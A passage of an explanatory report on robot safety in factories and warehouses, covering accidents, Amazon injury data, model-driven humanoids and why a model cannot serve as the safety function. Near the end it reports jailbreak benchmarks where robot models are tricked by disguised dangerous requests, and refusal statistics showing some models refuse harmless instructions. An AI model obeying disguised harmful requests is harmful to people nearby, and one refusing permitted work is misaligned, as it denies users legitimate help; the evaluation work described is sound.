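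The findings on temporary workers are more useful, because they show a risk that the industry categories hide. Of the 158 claims in the service sector, 114 came from agencies that supply temporary staff, and 98 of those workers were in manufacturing. Agency workers in factories accounted for at least nine per cent of all the claims. Nobody can tell whether their risk was higher than that of permanent staff without knowing how many hours they worked near robots. Suresh and colleagues think it may be higher, since temporary workers often don't know the workplace and may have had too little safety training. They point to practices that OSHA and NIOSH jointly recommend for temporary workers, such as stating in contracts who is responsible for safety.

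## Mobile robots, warehouse pace and the overall effect on injuries

A collaborative arm may have no fence, but it usually stays in one place, so people can learn where the danger is. Driverless carts and forklifts travel the aisles where people walk, and mobile robots were involved in seven of the 41 deaths that Layne counted.

### How a driverless vehicle finds its way

Early driverless carts followed a wire under the floor or a strip of tape on top of it. Laser-guided vehicles instead use a sweeping laser to find reflectors placed around the building, and calculate their position from the directions of those reflectors. Engineers still plan the routes in advance, so regular staff know where to expect traffic. Newer vehicles, often called autonomous mobile robots, compare their sensor readings with a stored map and can plan a way around a pallet that blocks the aisle. This makes it easier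 to change the layout, but it also makes a vehicle's path harder to predict.

Many of these vehicles carry a laser scanner much like the one in a collaborative cell, with an outer warning field that slows the vehicle and an inner stop field that halts it. The fields point in the direction of travel, and the stop field has to be longer than the vehicle's stopping distance. Suppose a cart takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by one metre per second every second. It needs almost 1.6 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, but only 28 centimetres from 0.5 metres per second. The stop field can therefore shrink as the vehicle slows, which lets the vehicle pull up close to a rack.

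Unlike a fence, the scanner's fields move with the vehicle. But a scanner typically covers only a flat slice of space a little above the floor. It may not detect someone who leans over the vehicle or is already too close to be inside the field.

### A forklift that restarted itself

On 9 December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling plant in Washington State. Strips of plastic wrap would tear off the pallets of bottles it carried and stick to its forks. When a strip hung in front of a safety sensor, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the strip. Other employees said this happened frequently, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018).

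The manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The vehicle would then stay still until someone reset it by hand. If nobody pressed the emergency stop, the vehicle resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone.

Nobody saw the accident begin. An alarm sounded, and shortly afterwards a colleague heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw the man slumped over the vehicle. The vehicle started moving again before the colleague could reach the emergency stop. Investigators believe the man had bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensor's field, to pull out a strip of plastic. Once he had removed the plastic, the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

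Automatic restart is sensible when the obstacle is a person crossing the aisle, since a manual reset for every passer-by would slow production. It is very dangerous when someone has to reach into the machine to remove the obstacle, because removing it can restart the machine while they are still reaching in. The service worker who cleaned a light-beam reflector was hurt in the same way.

Signs on the forklift warned workers not to stand beneath the raised forks, and state rules already required employers to keep people out from under them. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries recommended that employers add the manufacturer's safety requirements to their own procedures, train workers and carry out spot checks. These measures still depend on a worker remembering to press a button during a routine chore. Claims Journal reports that the plant bought long-handled snipping tools,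 which are a better remedy because they let workers remove the plastic without putting their bodies under the forks. Wrapping that didn't tear, or a restart button for this kind of stop, would also have helped.

### The second vehicle

On 12 June 2021, a worker was servicing an automated guided vehicle (AGV) when another one drove up and hit him with its forks, breaking his leg. The short summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* doesn't explain why the second vehicle didn't stop. Forklifts in general have to drive their forks right up to a pallet, so they cannot stop for every object in front of the forks.

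Switching off and locking the first vehicle would not have protected this worker. After Wanda Holbrook's death, engineers could reprogram the doors of her assembly line to stop all the neighbouring robots, because their number was fixed. In a warehouse, however, any vehicle in the fleet may come down the aisle, so the employer has to move the broken vehicle off the others' routes or close that part of the route in the traffic-control software.

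Like many accidents at fixed robots, both accidents began with non-routine work close to a machine that could still move. But neither machine was in a cell, so there was no gate that could have stopped it. The people at risk are also different. Maintenance staff usually have at least some training in lockout, whereas the man in Washington coordinated a loading dock.

Mobile machines also create new places where a person can be trapped. The die-cast company could remove its steel pole after the 1984 death, but it isn't possible to remove every wall that a vehicle might approach. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a worker who was moving the power cable of a remote-controlled demolition machine. The remote on his waist bumped against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. The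 paper recommends redefining the danger zone as the work proceeds and considering radio tags that warn when a person is too close.

### Do robots make factories safer?

Accident records show how robots hurt people but not how many injuries they prevent. A robot that takes over heavy lifting may prevent several back injuries for every finger it crushes. To find the overall effect, researchers have to compare all injuries, including those that involve no robot, in places with more and fewer robots.

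Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, did this for the United States from 2005 to 2011. OSHA collected injury rates from about 80,000 workplaces a year, but no data showed which of them had robots. The researchers therefore estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots by combining the share of its workers in each industry in 1990 with the number of robots per worker in that industry nationwide. An area with many car workers in 1990, for example, counted as more exposed when carmakers installed robots.

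Local conditions might still affect both robots and injuries. To reduce this problem, they predicted American exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries. They then estimated the effect of an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers:

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers a year | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 (16%) |
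| Injuries leading to days off, restricted work or a job transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 (20%) |
| Injuries leading to days off | 2.15 | +0.13 (not significant) |

Manufacturing accounts for the overall result, with 1.75 fewer injuries per 100 workers, or 28 per cent of the sector's average. The researchers found no sign that the most exposed areas had already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001. They also found that exposed areas had fewer people in physically demanding occupations, which is a plausible reason for the decline. Their German data support these findings, as does a Chinese study of manufacturing workers described in Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*.

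This is good evidence that robots reduced injuries in factories, but mainly the milder ones. Injuries that kept people off work did not fall noticeably, and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about six per cent. Gihleb and colleagues point out that another researcher considers the figures on days off work unreliable. Their estimate that robots saved about $1.7 billion a year in injury costs is too high, because it applies the average effect to everyone who worked in 2011, although only manufacturing showed a clear benefit.

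The same study found that deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by 10.5 per cent with the extra robots, a rise that the researchers attribute to pressure on jobs. They found no comparable harm to mental health in Germany, where robots had not caused disruptive job losses.

None of this establishes whether robots make warehouses safer. The study's definition of an industrial robot excludes automated storage systems, and its estimate for transport is compatible with anything from 2 fewer injuries per 100 workers to 2.5 more.

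### Faster work at Amazon

Amazon began using mobile robots on a large scale after it bought the manufacturer Kiva Systems in 2012, and ten years later it had 350,000 of them, according to Verdict. The robots drive under tall shelving units and carry them to workers at fixed stations, usually across floors that are closed to other staff. The people who store and pick items no longer walk the aisles and rarely come into contact with a moving robot.

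Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones, according to Carrier Management's (2020) summary of an investigation by the news organisation Reveal. That leaves as little as nine seconds per item, instead of about 36. In 2015, OSHA warned the company about ergonomic risks at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey.

Reveal also found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was more than 50 per cent higher at warehouses with robots than at those without, as Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reported. But this simple comparison doesn't show that the robots caused the difference. Brookings notes that companies may have more reason to install robots where the risk of injury is already high.

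Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, examined yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the person missed work. Robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones.

To test whether pace was responsible, the researchers looked at Prime Day, Black Friday and other busy periods. More work and more staff should increase injuries of every kind in every warehouse. If the pace at robotic stations does particular harm, sprains and strains should increase more than cuts and fractures, and the difference should be larger in warehouses with robots. The researchers found this pattern, which is stronger evidence than the weekly totals in *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a union-backed analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center. The Center counted 1,032 serious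 injuries in the week of Prime Day 2024, about a third more than the week before, but did not adjust for hours worked.

Workers' online posts also suggest a trade-off. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), some who worked alongside robots called the job "not physically exhausting" but reported targets two to three times as high as in other warehouses. Some felt burnt out by the repetition.

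Amazon uses robots in warehouses for smaller goods and sends larger items to other buildings, which weakens the comparison. Heavy boxes and small parcels probably cause different injuries even without robots. This could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of warehouse, but it less obviously explains the extra strains in busy periods.

Whether 77 per cent more minor injuries is a bad result also depends on whether injuries are counted per worker or per item picked. Each worker's risk of a minor injury went up, but if workers really picked two to three times as many items, the number of minor injuries per item fell by between 11 and 41 per cent.

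### Amazon and its critics

Amazon and its critics largely rely on the same injury reports. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated these rates from the company's submissions to OSHA, for warehouses and delivery sites with and without robots:

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days off work | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
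| Other | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Injuries that led to days off work fell by more than half, while those that led to light duty rose by about a third. The combined total fell by only five per cent. The table doesn't show whether this is because injuries became less severe or because Amazon became better at finding light work for people who would previously have stayed at home.

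The Center and Amazon each cite the measure that favours their case. The Center calls both groups of injuries "serious" and finds 5.9 per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies'. Amazon emphasises injuries that led to days off work, which it says fell by 65 per cent worldwide over five years. By that measure, its American warehouses did better than its competitors' in 2024. A company representative told The Nation (2024) that the reporting categories are "subjective".

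The measured improvement also depends on the starting year. The Center measures from 2020, when Amazon had temporarily relaxed its speed rules because of the pandemic. Amazon measures from 2019 and reports that all recorded American injuries fell 28 per cent by 2023. That implies a rate of about nine per 100 workers in 2019, so the improvement since then is probably real. Amazon says the newest figures, for 2025, show further improvement worldwide.

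The change in how injuries are classified also makes the warehouse study harder to interpret. A 40 per cent fall in severe injuries and a 77 per cent rise in minor ones would reduce the total only if severe injuries were originally almost twice as common as minor ones. Across Amazon, severe injuries were less common than minor ones in 2020, but the company's figures imply they were about one and a half times as common in 2019. Robots may therefore have increased the total number of injuries substantially or hardly at all.

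### What the Senate inquiry found

*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by staff of the Democratic-led majority on the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, is mainly about the speed of work. Investigators interviewed workers 135 times over 18 months and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The report describes pressure to work fast in warehouses with and without robots, so the pace at robotic stations cannot be attributed to the robots alone.

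The most important evidence comes from Amazon's own studies. In 2020 an internal team, Project Soteria, examined two pandemic policies, which gave workers more time off and paused discipline for those who worked too slowly. The team found that both policies reduced the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Senior managers refused, citing productivity and on-time delivery. In 2021 a second team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. Amazon tested a way to enforce the limit and then decided not to adopt it.

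Amazon replied that its economists had found Project Soteria's methods flawed, and that the Elderwand trial of forced breaks had not worked. It also pointed to a case in Washington State, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, a decision upheld on appeal. The ruling is a serious objection to treating the link between pace and injuries as proven, but regulators' failure to prove one case is not evidence that the pace is safe.

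Amazon's other argument is weaker. The company says that speed can't cause injuries, because injuries fell while deliveries became faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers and removing steps from the process. Those changes can speed up deliveries without anyone picking faster, so the trend is weak evidence about whether faster picking causes injuries.

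### Contact and pace

A strained shoulder at a picking station and a chest crushed under a forklift may both involve robots, but they require different remedies. Scanners and safety controllers prevent contact, but they don't protect a worker from the strain of lifting 3,000 items from shelves that arrive exactly on time. A keyword search for "robot" would probably miss a strain injury like this.

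The pace of work depends partly on the machine and partly on management. ASIS International's *Warehouse Automation and the Effect on the Workplace* describes warehouses where workers follow a robotic cart that keeps them at "defined walking and picking speeds". Other systems hold goods until the worker is ready. Leif Jentoft, co-founder of a company that makes picking robots, told Supply Chain Dive that robots could provide faster service without putting the pressure on workers.

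For that to happen, employers would have to let workers keep some of the time that robots save. They can also vary the tasks, as George Mason University suggests, or change the movements. Amazon says its software now directs workers to store and pick items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of five per cent. That is a small reduction for someone who makes twice as many lifts at a robotic station.

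## General-purpose models begin to choose the movements

The robot arms in the accident records mostly repeated stored programs, and engineers had planned the routes of many of the driverless vehicles. In principle, anyone could look up where such a machine would go. In a model-driven robot, a foundation model works out the movements while the robot is running, so nobody can list them in advance.

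An arm taught to move a metal bracket from a bin to a tray goes to the same stored positions every time, so if a bracket lies five centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it. Factories often add a camera that corrects for such shifts, but the rest of the path stays the same.

A vision-language-action model is a foundation model that generates robot movements. It takes the latest camera images, the robot's current joint angles and an instruction such as "put the bracket in the tray", and produces the next second or so of movement. The robot makes that movement, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. Even a shadow or a worker's sleeve in the images may change the arm's path, and no engineer can predict how.

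Developers usually take a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google introduced an early example, RT-2, in 2023. Newer models can fold clothes, plug in connectors, assemble small parts and make coffee, according to *HuGe* (2026), a study of humanoid robots. The study's representative designs are GR00T, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and π, from the start-up Physical Intelligence.

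The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that this undermines industrial safety standards. The standards were based on the assumption that anyone who can map an arm's path can limit its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire, and the paper argues that nobody can build a cage around behaviour that emerges as the robot works. The argument is fair for a robot that cleans a kitchen, because people use the same space, but wrong for an arm bolted to a factory floor. A fence that encloses everything the arm can reach works equally well whatever chooses the movements. Engineers do lose the option of relying on the path, for example by putting a workbench in a corner where the program never takes the arm.

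### From an instruction to a movement

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a set of models that can control an entire humanoid robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration with Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin.

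An instruction like this goes first to a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"). The reasoning model also receives live video, splits the job into steps and keeps track of them. It outputs only text, so it cannot move a motor directly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how developers register other software as tools, which the reasoning model calls when a step requires them. One tool is the action model, the vision-language-action model that turns each step into movement.

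*CLIFT* (2026) used a smaller Gemini model to run a different humanoid, the Unitree G1. The action model produces 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, as target angles for the arms and hands and a speed and direction for the legs. A separate joint controller, trained by trial and error, converts these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. Once the robot has carried out all 1.6 seconds of movement, the action model plans the next stretch.

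During those 1.6 seconds, the action model does not respond to anything new in the camera images. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 2.6 metres in that time, more than the 1.90-metre safe distance in the earlier example. Shorter stretches would reduce the delay, but the model would have to run more often.

The reasoning model has to judge when each step is finished, or the robot might let go of the can before it is in the bin. To test this, Google divided videos of tasks into five stages of progress and had the model assign each frame to a stage. ER 2 was right 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an accuracy of 91.3 per cent and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Hansen and Xu say the model responds in less than a second, which they consider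 necessary for operating robots safely. But an arm moving at one metre per second travels almost a metre in 0.96 seconds, so even if the model responds quickly, a timing error of that size is acceptable only for slow movements or for robots with other protection.

Reasoning also takes time. In *VoLo* (2026), a research system that also treats the action model as a tool, the arm keeps moving while the reasoning model monitors it. If the model has to keep reasoning in the middle of a task, the software holds the robot still. A bystander could easily mistake the paused robot for one that is switched off, as with an arm waiting for a signal. But the paused robot's next movement depends on when a computation ends, which the bystander can't observe.

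In an industrial installation, the safety controller is not involved in these decisions. It works the same way as it does with a stored program, although cutting the power to a two-legged robot like Apollo would make it fall.

### Success rates in factories and warehouses

Google DeepMind released the next version of its action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026, along with results from two Mercedes-Benz plants. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 robots worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96 per cent of the time.

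It is hard to know how reliable this figure is. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts the trial included, how long it lasted or how fast the line ran. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80 to almost 100 per cent. With 9,600 successes in 10,000 attempts, it would be within half a percentage point of 96.

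What happened in the other four per cent also matters. At 60 brackets an hour, the robot would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. It might pick up a dropped bracket by itself, or a person might have to step in. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, recommends that robot tests account for human interventions and how the robot recovers. The published results of the Mercedes trial don't include an intervention rate.

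The robots needed further training for this job. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of it improved the model's performance considerably, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line, according to another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The small drop is encouraging, because robots trained in a laboratory often have trouble when the lighting or layout changes.

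Google DeepMind also tested the new model in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks. 智东西 gives the success rates for some of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
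| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The improvement is large, but results vary widely between tasks. The July version showed a similar spread. It could unscrew a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but tie a rubbish bag only 44 per cent and seal a ziplock bag only 40 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A buyer therefore can't assume that a robot that sorts brackets well will manage the next job in the factory.

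These percentages measure whether the robot finished the job, not whether it was safe. Most failures are probably harmless, such as dropping a bracket on the floor. A robot that swings its elbow past someone's face would still count as successful if it then put the bracket in the right container.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a mechanism that adjusts the robot's movements during a task to avoid physical hazards. According to 智东西, the mechanism increased the rate at which robots completed tasks safely by 33 per cent near obstacles and by 43 per cent near people. The 智东西 report does not include the rates themselves. A rise from 30 to 43 per cent and a rise from 65 to 93 per cent would both be increases of 43 per cent, and neither final rate would make the robot safe enough to stand next to.

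There is less information about warehouses. In 2026 the American start-up Figure AI streamed its humanoids sorting more than 10,000 packages with its Helix-02 system. The robots occasionally paused because of errors, and the OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* records no harm to anyone. The stream shows that the robots can work for a long time, which a short clip can't, but the entry doesn't include how often they paused or whether a person had to help.

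The best public figures for late 2026 come from a proof of concept and a live stream. Google offers its newest action model only to robotics partners. Companies may have better data from their own sites, but they have not published enough for outsiders to calculate how often these robots fail dangerously.

### Do models recognise physical danger?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but this does not necessarily make a robot safe. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a *Science Robotics* paper arguing that the effort to align AI with human values falls "dangerously short" of what robots need. A robot may receive a dangerous instruction, such as to put a fork in a live socket. A harmless instruction, such as to wipe the cooker, can also become dangerous if someone turns on a hotplate.

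Early tests concentrated on dangerous instructions, which a robot only has to refuse. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that the methods developed for these cases work badly when a danger arises during a harmless task, because they can only abort the task. A useful household robot would have to deal with the hazard and finish the job.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks cover both kinds of danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced the second version to test whether models know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, it has three parts:

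- Injury: the model judges physical risks and how severe an injury would be, from text, images or video.
- Constraints: the model has to respect the limits of a particular robot, such as its maximum force or reach.
- Video: the model has to detect a danger as it develops.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives an example of this kind of video analysis. Given a clip of a child near an electrical outlet, a model identified electric shock as the risk and calculated that the last chance to intervene was at 3.5 seconds.

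*ARC* reports that models tested on the benchmark understood danger better from text than from video, and that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Smaller models that run on the robot itself also scored lower than large ones in data centres, which matters because a robot that has to work without an internet connection depends on a small model. Parada reports that developers can adapt Google's On-Device 2 model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This makes it easy to put a model in charge of a body whose limits it has barely encountered in training. However, the tests are older than the newest models, and further training in reasoning about such limits has already improved scores on the constraints part of the benchmark.

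Whether a model refuses a dangerous instruction depends heavily on the kind of instruction. *RoboJailBench* (2026) tested several models on sets of harmful and harmless goals, first without trying to trick them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the predecessor of ER 2, refused 99 per cent of the harmful goals in a set about cars but only 65 per cent in the set where it did worst. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, refused 76 per cent of the harmful goals in that same set. Greater caution can also lead a model to refuse harmless instructions. In another set, Gemini 3 Flash refused almost 99 per cent of the harmful goals but also about 12 per cent of the harmless ones.

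ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests how well the reasoning model supervises the action model. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These are sensible things to test, since the reasoning model decides what the action model will do next. But *ARC* notes that the benchmark doesn't certify a complete robot or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

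The latest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, appeared in November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5. It contains hundreds of prompts, across dozens of scenarios, that disguise dangerous requests as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for ER 2. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) stresses that the higher score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms.

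That is a big improvement. If someone gave a robot one such disguised request a day, one would get through about every five or six days at ER 2's rate and about every 200 days at Argon's. But the benchmark only tests how a model responds to prompts, so it can't show that the robot will move safely after an acceptable prompt or notice a person who walks in halfway through.

### Why the model cannot be the safety function

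If a factory removed the fence, the scanner and the safety controller and relied on the model to avoid hurting people, the model would become the safety function and would have to be as reliable as any other. The usual requirement for robots is performance level d, which permits at most one dangerous failure per million hours.

If the robot performs 60 tasks an hour and fails at one per cent of them, a lower failure rate than in the Mercedes trial, it fails 0.6 times an hour. If one failure in a thousand involves a movement that could injure a person next to the robot, and someone is always there, the robot would endanger someone 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 times an hour, or about once in 70 days of continuous running. This rate is 600 times the upper limit for level d.

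The dangerous share is a guess, because nobody has published a measured figure, and it will differ between a robot that folds towels and one that holds a knife. The result changes in proportion to each assumption:

| Failed tasks | Dangerous share of failures | Dangerous failures per hour | Compared with the level d limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0024 | 2,400 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0006 | 600 times |
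| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00006 | 60 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000006 | 6 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000006 | 0.6 times |

To meet the limit, developers would have to make dangerous failures at least 600 times rarer than in the example. They might do this by reducing failures in general, making the remaining ones harmless, or both.

The comparison with level d is only rough. A broken gate switch may go unnoticed for weeks, while a bad movement lasts a second or two and hurts only a person who is in its path. Assuming that someone is always there therefore overstates the danger. But even if a person were in the way only one per cent of the time, the result would still be six times the limit. The example also understates the danger by treating every successful task as safe.

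A model might already be much safer than this, but proving it would be very difficult. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about three million hours of operation without one. Running day and night, that would take one robot 342 years, or a thousand robots 125 days. Even if none of the 10,000 packages in Figure's stream involved a dangerous movement, this would only show that such movements occur in fewer than about three packages in 10,000. At 60 packages an hour, the rate could still be up to 18,000 times the limit.

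Engineers don't have to test a gate switch for that long, because they can calculate its performance level from the known failure rates of its parts and from how well the system detects faults. A model has no parts with known failure rates. Its failures depend on the scenes it encounters, so a long safe record in one factory is weaker evidence that it will be safe in another. Developers also keep changing their models. Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 little more than three months after version 2, and a developer could not assume that the old version's safety record still applied to the new one.

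Google's documents support keeping the model out of this role. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. ER 2 can halt a humanoid when a person comes near, but Google warns on a safety page written for an earlier version that such a feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

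### What a separate safety layer can and cannot limit

The alternative is to let the model choose the movements and have a separate safety layer limit them. This layer consists of the safety controller, its sensors and the devices that stop the robot. It doesn't need to predict what the model will do. For example, it can keep the arm below a set speed whether the model has misinterpreted a shadow or an instruction, or followed an instruction from someone who wanted to cause harm. Developers can also replace the model without changing the safety program, as long as the limits still suit the robot's job.

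This independence requires stricter limits. An engineer can measure the force and stopping distance of a taught program along one known path, but the limits for a model-driven robot have to be safe for every posture the arm can reach and every object it might pick up. In the earlier example, an arm with an effective mass of 15 kilograms could move at up to 0.26 metres per second where it might trap a hand. If the model can pick up anything that weighs up to ten kilograms, the designer has to assume 25 kilograms, and the limit falls to 0.20 metres per second. The robot has to obey that limit even with an empty gripper, unless the safety layer can measure the load reliably.

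A more serious problem is that a robot can hurt someone without exceeding any limit on speed, force or distance. It could slowly carry a cup of acid to a worker and gently put it down where the worker expects a drink, or it could hand hot coffee to a child. These actions are dangerous because of what the object is and who receives it, and the safety layer has no information about either.

If engineers gave the safety layer a camera and a model that identifies the contents of cups, the layer would be too complex to test thoroughly, and engineers would again have to prove that a model is reliable. If both layers used the same model, they would also make the same mistakes.

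Researchers are developing checks that sit between the model and the safety controller. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a detector called SAFE that uses a model's internal signals to predict when the robot is about to fail at handling an object. Another method, SAFE-SMART, translates written safety requirements into formal conditions and checks recorded movements against them. Such a condition could forbid carrying an open container of acid over a person. It would define the forbidden movement exactly, but the system would still have to identify the contents as acid. A barcode on the container might identify them more reliably than a camera image of the liquid.

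These checks can reduce the number of dangerous actions without having to meet level d, as long as the safety controller still guards against blows and crushing. But if they miss a hazard that depends on meaning, there may be no other safeguard to catch it. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese: each slice has holes, but together they stop most accidents. Limits on speed and force don't protect against the acid, so preventing that harm depends entirely on the model's understanding and on the rules about where and how people use the robot.

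Those rules can be very effective. A company can keep dangerous substances out of the robot's reach, and a robot that sorts only metal brackets needs no information about acid. But each restriction removes some of the flexibility that companies would buy a general-purpose model for. The laboratory tasks for Gemini Robotics 2.5 already included transferring liquids with a pipette, where the danger may depend almost entirely on what the liquid is.

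## Balancing robots: when stopping the machine is itself a hazard

As a last resort, a safety controller cuts the power. This works for an arm bolted to the floor because its brakes then hold it in place. A balancing robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, falls unless its motors keep it upright, so cutting the power, the most basic industrial safeguard, can injure someone.

### Why a humanoid falls

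A humanoid's feet cover a small area of floor, and the robot stays up only while it can keep its weight over that area. Sensors measure how far the body has tilted, and motors in the legs keep pushing it back. China's first national standards for humanoids require the robot to update its measurements of its joints and posture at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body movement at least 50 times a second, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of these figures, told the newspaper that a humanoid with slower measurements can hardly move.

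A balancing robot that loses power stops correcting its balance. Its knees may fold, or its joints may be stiff enough for it to topple like a pole. A rigid robot 1.8 metres tall that already leans by five degrees takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor. That is enough time for someone who sees it coming to step away, but probably not for someone kneeling beside it with their back turned.

A humanoid standing still on its feet therefore always has its motors powered to hold its position, much like an arm after a category 2 stop.

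### How much energy a fall releases

The energy of a fall is the robot's weight multiplied by the height its centre of mass drops. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor can release at most 70 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 620 joules. That is almost 400 times the 1.6 joules that the formula for collaborative robots gives for a brief blow to the chest at the force limit of 280 newtons.

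Only part of this energy would reach a person. The floor absorbs much of it, and a robot that hits someone nearby has not finished falling. For a rough estimate, the robot can be treated as a rigid, uniform pole 1.8 metres tall that pivots at its feet and hits a person with its top. The effective mass at the top is then a third of the total, about 23 kilograms. The last two columns use the standard's values for the chest:

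| Distance to the person (m) | Tilt at impact | Speed of the top (m/s) | Energy released (J) | Energy into the person (J) | Compared with the chest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15° | 1.3 | 21 | 13 | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 30° | 2.7 | 83 | 52 | 33 times |
| 1.3 | 45° | 3.9 | 181 | 114 | 73 times |

Within the robot's reach, someone standing further away is hit harder, because the robot has had longer to speed up. The chest limit is only a rough comparison, since at small tilts the top of the robot would be at head height. A real humanoid would also bend, and if its knees gave way first, most of the energy would go straight down. But even if a person received only a tenth of the energy in the middle row, that would be more than three times the limit.

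Anything the robot carries adds to the total. A 23-kilogram load that drops one metre releases another 220 joules or so.

The fall also enlarges the danger zone, because a humanoid can land on anything within about its own height of its feet, in any direction. The usual formula for a safe distance includes how far a robot travels while braking, but has no term for a fall afterward.

A robot that falls on someone may stay on top of them. A 70-kilogram robot weighs almost 690 newtons, while the limit for sustained force on the chest is 140 newtons. The die-cast operator in 1984 died from this kind of sustained force. Cutting the power might at least have stopped that robot from pushing, but it would not remove the weight of a humanoid lying on someone.

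### How Digit learned to stop

The obvious remedy is a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to rest before cutting the power. A balancing robot has to come to rest in a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or squatting.

The American company Agility Robotics reached this solution in stages with Digit, a two-legged robot that carries bins and baskets in factories and warehouses. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. If Digit lost communication with the controller, it fell over, "creating new risks not previously accounted for".

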